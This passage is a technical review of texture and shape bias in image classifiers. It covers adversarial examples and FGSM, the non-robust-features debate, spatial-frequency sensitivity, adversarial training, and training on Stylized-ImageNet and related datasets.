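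DINOv2's ability depends on relating distant parts of the image. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers let each patch in a middle layer attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant patches. The score also depends on how a transformer represents position. Versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16 that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 39% and 53%, compared with 24% for the standard version. So the score can be improved without captions or a very large dataset.

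Training on either repainted photographs or crafted noise raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the configural score. In a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, the regions that most influenced the answer were often still small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object. This seems to conflict with the increase in shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73 that Kim and colleagues measured, but their images can be recognised from pieces of contour as well as from the whole. Repainted photographs may therefore teach a network to use local contours better without teaching it much about how they fit together.

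## Why small crafted noise fools image classifiers

Someone can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer by computing a change to the image that people can hardly see. Researchers often discuss this weakness together with texture bias, partly because training on crafted noise raises a network's shape bias. Texture bias concerns which visible property decides the answer, such as a cat's fur or its outline, whereas sensitivity to crafted noise concerns how much the answer changes when many pixels change by tiny amounts.

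### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network name a wrong class of their choice. For an image x and a wrong class *l*, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here r is the change, f is the network's predicted class, and the last condition keeps all *m* pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The exact answer is hard to find, so the researchers approximated it by minimising the size of the change plus the network's loss for class *l*. They adjusted the pixels and kept the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights.

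The method worked on every image and every network tested. AlexNet classified a series of photographs correctly but classified the altered versions as "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. The average change was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise is far less harmful than crafted noise. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, crafted noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

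Noise crafted for one network can also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. When they enlarged the noise crafted for one network to a standard deviation of 0.1, it caused errors on 98% of images in a network of a different size trained on the same half, and on 43% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused errors on fewer than 3%. Before the enlargement, the crafted noise had caused errors on only 26% and 6%. Even so, networks trained on different halves shared some weaknesses, so the weaknesses can't all be accidents of one training run.

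### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered among the normal ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this with a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If no input may change by more than ε, the most harmful change moves every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight:

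$$\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\eta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

In this formula, n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the noise raises or lowers each input by ε = 0.007, each input shifts the score by 0.00007. Crafted noise makes all these shifts point the same way, so they add up to 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. With random noise, most of the shifts cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 here, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00007, or about 0.027. Crafted noise moves the score about 388 times as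 far as random noise of the same size typically does.

Deep networks are not linear, but they consist largely of linear operations. A unit that sets negative sums to zero, for example, is linear wherever its sum is positive. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of an image and used the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

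The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts each input value of an image by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the network's loss for the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives this direction for every input value at once, so the method needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε at 0.25, which leaves digits readable, FGSM caused errors on 89.4% of the MNIST test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 caused errors on 87%.

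Texture bias can't be the general cause of sensitivity to crafted noise, because the noise also fools classifiers of handwritten digits. A handwritten digit is a plain stroke on an empty background, so only its shape distinguishes a 3 from a 7. Yet FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, in which noise crafted for one network fools another. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so noise in the same direction tends to mislead them both. Goodfellow and colleagues crafted noise for a deep network and tested a linear classifier on the same images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

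*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but proposed a different one based on overfitting. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the linear explanation's main assumption. The networks it tested divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. They did not, and the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This rules out the strict version, though small changes can still add up if the network responds in roughly similar ways across neighbouring regions. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*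 (2026).

The score of a clean photograph is also a sum over 150,528 inputs, so a shift of 10.5 changes the answer only if the clean score is within 10.5 of the boundary between classes. The calculation explains why crafted noise is so much stronger than random noise, but not why training gives so much weight to faint differences.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks give weight to faint differences because those differences help them classify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the most harmful small change δ:

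$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose photographs of cats are brighter by 0.003 at some pixels and darker by 0.003 at others, always in the same pattern. Nobody would notice the pattern, but over 150,528 inputs it could add up to a reliable clue. A change of 0.007 per input would reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that people can't see and that a small change can reverse.

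Their key experiment tests whether crafted noise contains such patterns:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and added crafted noise until the network named that class. A photograph might still show a dog to any person while the network answered "frog".
3. They changed the label to the target class, in this case "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

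To people, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. But when the target classes were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog was labelled "frog", for example, and the new network scored 43.7%.

The second result is stronger evidence, despite the lower score. In that version, every training image of a dog was labeled "frog". A network that had learned from the visible properties would call clean dogs frogs and score below 10%. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns in the noise that also occur in clean photographs of the target class. The researchers repeated both versions on nine groups of animals from ImageNet and got 87.9% and 64.4%. These scores are harder to interpret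 because more than half of the ImageNet classes in the nine groups are dog breeds.

Under this account, transfer also happens because networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images from the second version. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by noise crafted for the original network.

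### Noise with no useful pattern

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, each with a response from Ilyas and colleagues. Three of the replies included reruns or variations of the relabelling experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the noise might contain weak traces of robust features that a network could learn from. He trained a linear classifier using only ten simple features that small changes provably cannot reverse. Trained on the images with random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the result for the ImageNet animals.) Trained on the images with fixed targets, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so traces of robust features do not explain the 43.7%.

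The definition of a non-robust feature is less secure. Goh pointed out in another reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that a robust, useful feature combined with a fragile, useless one would also count as non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that a network could not have learned to classify clean photographs from such combinations.

Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without crafted noise. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, then kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the result of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this effect. Ilyas and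 colleagues reply that the leaked information is what they mean by useful features. For example, if the first network labels a horse in a green field a "frog", the new one can learn that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

The most important reply is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran crafted noise that made one network name the target class while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. This should remove any pattern that networks in general find useful. The noise fooled the network it was crafted for 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard noise. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class relabelled as the next. A network trained on images with standard noise classified 23.7% of clean photographs correctly.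 One trained with the new noise classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, as expected if it had learned only from what people can see.

Only some crafted noise contains patterns that predict the label. Nakkiran called the rest bugs, and showed with a toy example that they can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but after the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse almost any answer. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data.

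Ilyas and colleagues accept both results and respond that they never claimed all crafted noise exploits useful features. Nakkiran's noise also weakens Wallace's explanation. Its labels match the first network's answers just as well as those of standard noise, but the new network does not learn to classify clean photographs from them, so agreement with a trained network is not enough to teach a new one. Researchers still distinguish the two kinds of noise, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls noise that does not use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

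Researchers also disagree about what the useful faint patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them may be small but highly predictive parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than strange statistical traces. A slight change may be enough to trigger a network's response to these parts. That would fit the evidence from BagNets and the suppression test that networks rely heavily on small local shapes.

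### Fine detail

Work on spatial frequency connects crafted noise more directly with texture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Low-frequency patterns repeat only a few times across the image and carry broad forms, while high-frequency patterns repeat many times and carry fine detail. High frequencies correspond only partly to texture. Fur consists largely of high frequencies, but a zebra's stripes can be quite coarse, and a sharp outline also contains high frequencies.

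Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered the frequencies of images in several ways that left the objects recognisable. CNNs trained on one version sometimes did much worse on another, with gaps of up to 28%. Jo and Bengio concluded that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics of the training images rather than abstract concepts. These statistics include texture, but also properties of the whole image that are not texture.

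Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 photographs into low and high frequencies. They show eight photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone, which people can barely make out, but incorrectly from the low frequencies, which look almost like the original. These were selected examples, and low frequencies are much more useful overall. At the same cut-off, a network trained only on low frequencies scored 75% on ordinary test photographs, while one trained only on high frequencies scored 10%, no better than guessing. The second network may have failed partly because ordinary photographs look so different from its training images. During normal training, networks learned from low frequencies first and high frequencies later.

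Sensitivity to high frequencies in a network's first layer explains only a small part of its weakness to crafted noise. Wang and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by mixing each weight in the first layer's filters with its neighbours, which smooths the filters. They tested the result with projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack than FGSM that takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit, in this case 0.03 per input. The ordinary network classified 0.3% of the attacked images correctly, the smoothed one 8.6%, and a network trained on crafted noise 40.3%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 85.6% to 63.1%.

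Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks depend on. They showed 14 people and 76 networks greyscale ImageNet photographs with noise added in one narrow frequency band at a time. For each band, they found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50% in a choice among 16 categories. If little noise is needed, the band matters for recognition. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and measured its width in octaves (one octave is a doubling of frequency).

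The human curve was one octave wide, about as wide as the one for recognising letters. The networks' curves were much wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on crafted noise. Noise at frequencies that hardly affect people, including some low frequencies, can therefore disrupt a network.

Across all the networks, those with narrower curves tended to have more shape bias, and the width of the curve accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias. Among the networks trained on crafted noise, those with wider curves were more robust to it, and stronger training of this kind made the curves wider still. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the curve might make networks more robust, but their results for the networks trained on crafted noise point the other way.

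Even the link with shape bias depends on the networks compared. Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found that those with wider curves tended to have more shape bias (correlation 0.62). They also caution that the noise test uses only about 30 images per condition and does not work well for networks trained on crafted noise.

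### Training on crafted noise

The standard defence is adversarial training, a form of augmentation in which the altered copies contain crafted noise. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training crafts noise against the current network, then updates the weights on the noisy images with their correct labels. Unlike crops or mirror images, the noisy images must change as the network changes, because noise that worked earlier in training may no longer work. Crafting new noise for every batch makes training slow. Ilyas and colleagues used seven gradient steps per image.

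Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size made almost no difference. In a larger network, the error rate on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to 0.78%.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. The table shows the results of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They limited the total length of the change to each image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each input value by about 0.009.

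| Training | Clean photographs | Crafted noise, length 0.25 | Crafted noise, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

For the last two rows, the researchers rebuilt every training image. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the chosen network's last layer responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt image contained mainly the features that the network used. A new network trained on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network became considerably robust, even though its own training included no crafted noise. So robustness depends partly on which patterns the training images contain.

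A likely reason clean accuracy falls is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns, some of which help it classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, so the loss isn't inevitable in principle. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 70.7%. It also protected only against noise up to roughly the size used in training. When they tripled the noise limit from 0.03 to 0.09 per input, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% to 3.8%.

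Tests by Kim and colleagues and by Doshi and colleagues showed that adversarial training raises the shape-bias score without making networks noticeably better at recognising contours or arrangements of parts. The score may rise because a network that can't rely on faint detail responds less to painted textures, so it more often picks the class that matches the shape.

### Does more shape bias protect a network?

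If texture bias caused the sensitivity to crafted noise, any training that raised shape bias should also make networks more robust to that noise. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks, including some trained on crafted noise (adversarial training), some trained on repainted photographs, and others trained with many other methods. Across all 48, shape bias and accuracy under a weak PGD attack had a correlation of 0.47. But they found no correlation among the adversarially trained networks alone, and none among the others. The overall correlation must therefore come from the difference between the two groups, because adversarial training tends to raise both shape bias and robustness. A preference for low frequencies predicted robustness better, with a correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.53 among the networks without adversarial training.

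A more recent experiment improved both shape bias and robustness to crafted noise without adversarial training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight by training networks on images that were blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless at first and gradually became normal. In the version that balanced shape bias and accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs reached a shape bias of 0.83, compared with 0.34 after ordinary training, but lost 4.3 percentage points of clean accuracy. This kind of training also raised accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested from 11% to 39%, and under FGSM from 17% to 40%.

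These gains do not show that shape bias provided the protection. Lu and colleagues imitated poor contrast sensitivity by deleting the weakest frequency components from the training images, which directly removes many faint patterns. When they tested blur, contrast and colour separately, contrast had the largest effect on both shape bias and robustness. This deletion could easily have improved each one independently. The attacks may also have been fairly mild, since the ordinary network still classified 11% of the images correctly under PGD, while ordinary networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments fell to almost zero.

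## Training on photographs repainted in random styles

If a network relies on texture because texture predicts the label, training it on images where texture doesn't predict the label should reduce that reliance. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with Stylized-ImageNet, their repainted copy of ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on it classified cue-conflict images mostly by shape. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together also made networks more robust to corruption, but the most robust network did not have the strongest shape bias.

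### How the photographs were repainted

The style transfer behind the cue-conflict images adjusts the pixels of each picture many times over. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a picture 256 pixels wide. At that speed, one graphics card would need about seven months for ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. Their own method takes 0.027 seconds per picture, or about ten hours for the whole set. It has three steps:

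1. The first layers of VGG-19, with fixed weights, turn the photograph and the painting into feature maps.
2. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) gives each of the photograph's maps the mean and standard deviation of the painting's corresponding map.
3. A second network, called a decoder, turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

The formula for the second step is

$$x'_k \;=\; \mu_y \,+\, \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x_k-\mu_x)$$

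where x with the subscript *k* is the value at position *k* in one of the photograph's feature maps, and x′ is the new value. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the photograph's map (subscript *x*) or the painting's corresponding map (subscript *y*). Suppose a map that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions in the photograph, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6, 6, 14 and 14. The average is now as high as in the painting, so the decoder draws the brushstrokes. The strongest responses are still at the third and fourth positions, because the formula scales and shifts every position in the same way. This is why the contours stay roughly where they were.

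Geirhos and colleagues applied the method at full strength and repainted each photograph once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434. In an ordinary photograph, the average of a feature map may indicate how much fur there is, which helps to predict the label. After repainting, the average depends on the painting, and because the painting was drawn without regard to the photograph's class, it no longer helps. The cue-conflict images were made with a different technique, so a network could not score well on that test just by getting used to the quirks of the technique used for the training images.

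The separation of shape from texture is imperfect. On the dataset's web page, *Stylized ImageNet*, Geirhos describes the global shapes as only "(more or less) intact". Some of the original texture could also survive, because AdaIN changes only the mean and spread of each feature map, whereas the Gram matrix also records which features occur together.

### What small patches can still do

Geirhos and colleagues checked how much local information was left in the repainted images by training BagNets on them. BagNets classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

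| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on repainted images | Trained and tested on repainted images | Trained on repainted images, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

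The BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet to 10.0% on the repainted images, while ResNet-50 lost only 14 percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that repainting removes local texture cues and forces a network to relate distant parts of the image. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second goes too far, because the BagNet with 33-pixel patches cannot relate distant parts and still reached 48.9%, when guessing would give 0.5%. Repainting leaves local shapes, such as beaks, largely in place, which may be why this training had little effect on the configural shape score.

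The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on photographs scored only 16.4% on repainted images. Geirhos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that shape-based features carry over to new kinds of images. But they started every network trained on repainted images from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so the 82.6% may partly reflect what the network had learned from photographs. That earlier training probably doesn't account for the whole score, since the BagNet with 9-pixel patches started from the same kind of weights, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after training on repainted images.

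Going from repainted images to photographs is also easier than the reverse. For a network trained on tens of thousands of styles, a photograph can be just one more style, while a network trained only on photographs has to classify images in all the painted styles. Some of the difference in results could therefore arise even if shape had no special advantage.

### Shape bias, accuracy and robustness

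Training ResNet-50 only on repainted images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, making the bias almost as strong as people's in many categories. AlexNet and VGG-16 changed similarly. CNNs can evidently learn to prefer shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that when the shape and texture in images conflict, CNNs learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

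Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on both sets of images together, then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs alone. They tested each network on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, classifying the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, and detecting objects, which means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. For the detection task, they built detectors on top of their networks and scored them on a standard collection, Pascal VOC 2007; higher scores are better. Kim and colleagues measured the shape-bias figures in the last two rows on networks trained in these ways.

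| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error (mCE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted images | 81% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 23% | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training only on repainted images lowered accuracy on photographs by 16 percentage points. Training on both repainted images and photographs, then fine-tuning, raised it by 0.6 points. That network also trained for much longer than the ordinary one, but the extra training may not explain the gain. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for twice as long as usual, and its accuracy stayed at 76.4%.

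The gain in object detection was larger, from 70.7 to 75.1. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps with this task because the boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network with a shape bias of 81% was no better at detection than the ordinary network, and the best detector had almost the same shape bias as the ordinary one. The repainted images must have helped in some way that the shape-bias score doesn't measure.

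Joint training reduced the corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. The error fell for 13 of the 15 types of corruption, most of all for pixelated images (from 76.9 to 61.9), and rose slightly for zoom blur and changes in brightness.

The network trained only on repainted images handled blur much worse than the ordinary network. Its error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur. It also did much worse on JPEG compression and altered brightness, but it improved on all three kinds of noise. In a separate test of other distortions, such as lower contrast and a different kind of noise, it did worse than the ordinary network only on low-pass filtering, which blurs an image by removing its high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Adding ordinary photographs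 to the training removed most of the weakness, and the error for defocus blur fell to 69.6.

### Is shape the cause?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the network's reliance on shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. In support, they point out that the training images contained none of the corruptions in the test. They propose the same explanation for why people cope so well with distorted images.

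The network with by far the most shape bias had a slightly higher corruption error than the ordinary network, whereas it should have been the most robust if shape were the cause. The comparison slightly understates its robustness, because mCE counts all errors, including those the network would make without corruption. It misclassified 39.8% of clean photographs, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network, so corruption added fewer errors. Even so, joint training gave much better results with less than half the shape bias.

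Repainting also exposes a network to many colours, contrasts and fine patterns, and this variety might make it robust whether or not it learns more about shape. To test this, researchers need to compare networks that train on many styles without gaining shape bias with networks that gain shape bias without seeing many styles. Both groups should be about equally accurate on clean photographs. Later experiments with repainted edge maps came close to this design and suggested that the variety of styles causes the robustness.

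In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) tested which styles are useful by training networks on photographs together with copies repainted in the style of either paintings or other photographs. Both kinds of style improved accuracy on corrupted images, and on the larger of their two datasets, photographs worked about as well as paintings or better. When the style had to come from a photograph of the same class, the benefit shrank for two of the three style-transfer methods. The style apparently needs to differ enough from the photograph, but it doesn't need to be artistic. On the larger dataset, the networks had to recognise materials, which depends on texture, so the improvement there probably didn't come from switching from texture to object shape.

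More recent results also show that much of the benefit does not require repainting. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compared style transfer with TrivialAugment on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen simple change to each image, such as a colour shift or a rotation.

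| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| Style transfer | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 39.4% |
| Both | 70.1% | 44.4% |

Style transfer also raised accuracy on clean images, by 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points. Combining it with TrivialAugment worked best, so it adds something that TrivialAugment doesn't provide, but it makes training take two to three times as long. Siedel and colleagues, like Geirhos and colleagues, attribute its effect to the use of shape. That explanation is less compelling because TrivialAugment improved robustness more, through simple changes that don't replace an image's texture.

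### Giving labels to both shape and texture

Training on Stylized-ImageNet teaches a network to ignore texture, although texture is often useful. Li and colleagues note, for example, that a lemon and an orange are hard to tell apart by shape. A network they trained to use shape did well on obelisks but poorly on fur coats. Another, trained to use texture, did well on brain coral but poorly on trolleybuses, whose texture varies with the advertisements on their sides.

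Their method, called shape-texture debiased training, takes the style from another training photograph instead of a painting. Both photographs have a class, so the repainted image can have a mixed label:

$$\tilde{y} \;=\; \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}$$

With γ set to 0.8, the correct answer for an image of a chimpanzee with a lemon's texture is 80% "chimpanzee" and 20% "lemon". The researchers applied the style at half strength, made new combinations throughout training, and trained on the ordinary photographs as well.

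A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.4% for one trained normally, and the larger ResNet-152 improved from 78.6% to 79.8%. ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5, about the same reduction as Geirhos and colleagues got from joint training. The network therefore became more robust while still learning to use texture.

Debiased training also helped against crafted noise, raising accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack from 17.1% to 27.4%. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet scored 5.6%, partly because it was less accurate on clean photographs. But the attack also left it with a smaller share of its clean accuracy, about 9% compared with 22% for the ordinary network. A large increase in shape bias can therefore come with greater sensitivity to crafted noise.

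Li and colleagues also trained networks on the same kind of repainted images, labelled by shape alone or by texture alone. This shows how much depends on the labels rather than on exposure to the images. They retrained only the last layer for the test on materials.

| Labels of the repainted images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repainted images | 23.8% | 36.2% | 74.6% |
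| Shape | 27.9% | 40.6% | 73.3% |
| Texture | 24.3% | 36.7% | 79.2% |
| Both | 28.4% | 40.8% | 75.8% |

Training on the repainted images with texture labels hardly improved the recognition of sketches and other renditions, so seeing unusual styles is not enough. The network also needs labels that stay the same when an object's style changes. This result doesn't settle whether using shape improves recognition, because training with shape labels teaches a network both to use shape and to ignore changes of style.

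### Changing the style inside the network

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, applied AdaIN to a network's own feature maps instead of repainting pictures. One of the two training methods in their Style-Agnostic Networks (SagNets) gives each feature map a mean and standard deviation partway between its own and those of another training image, so that the later layers can't rely on these statistics.

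The second method adds a branch that receives the style statistics of one image combined with the spatial layout of another. The branch learns to predict the class from the style alone, while the earlier layers learn to make it fail. A weight λ controls how strongly they do so. The branch is not used after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

Nam and colleagues tested SagNets on PACS, a collection of about 10,000 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. They trained on three kinds of image and tested on the fourth. The average accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 79.3% to 83.3%. On sketches it rose from 68.4% to 76.3%, while on photographs it stayed at about 95%. The first method alone raised the average to 82.4%, and the second alone raised it to 81.2%.

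As λ increased, shape bias on the cue-conflict images tended to keep rising, but accuracy on PACS peaked at a λ of about 0.1 and then fell. Nam and colleagues think a larger λ makes training harder. They got the best results by changing the style in the third of ResNet-18's stages, or groups of layers. Changing it in earlier stages helped less, probably because the statistics there describe only colour and very fine texture. Changing it later may remove information about the object itself.

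### Matching objects in three dimensions

A network that had learned the three-dimensional form of objects should be able to recognise the same object from a new angle. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pictures of computer models of manufactured objects from 13 categories. In each trial, a person saw one object and chose which of two other pictures showed it from a different viewpoint. The wrong picture showed another object of the same category, so recognising the category did not help. The researchers tested 200 people, and took a network's choice to be the picture whose internal representation was more similar to that of the first picture.

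People were right 89% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The 25 ordinary CNNs averaged 70%, and three ResNet-50s trained on Stylized-ImageNet averaged 68%. With only three such networks, the two-point difference means little, but there is no sign that repainting helped. This is not very surprising, because Stylized-ImageNet changes an object's surface and never shows the same object from another side.

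Training on several views helped much more. A ResNet-50 that learned to represent two views of an object as similar scored 86%, while one trained to classify single views of the same computer models scored below 60%. But the improvement was partly specific to the training categories. When the researchers left all cars, aeroplanes or chairs out of training, the networks trained on several views did markedly worse on the missing category.

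## Training on silhouettes, edge maps and line drawings

Besides repainting photographs to replace their texture, researchers have tried removing the texture by training networks on silhouettes, edge maps or smoothed photographs. Networks easily learn to classify such images, and some then classify cue-conflict images by shape more often. But they seem to rely mostly on pieces of contour, and training on plain edge maps did not make them more robust to image corruption.

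### Making the images

A silhouette is made from a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Filling those pixels with one colour and the rest with another leaves only the object's outline. ImageNet's class labels don't include masks, so a person or a second network has to make them.

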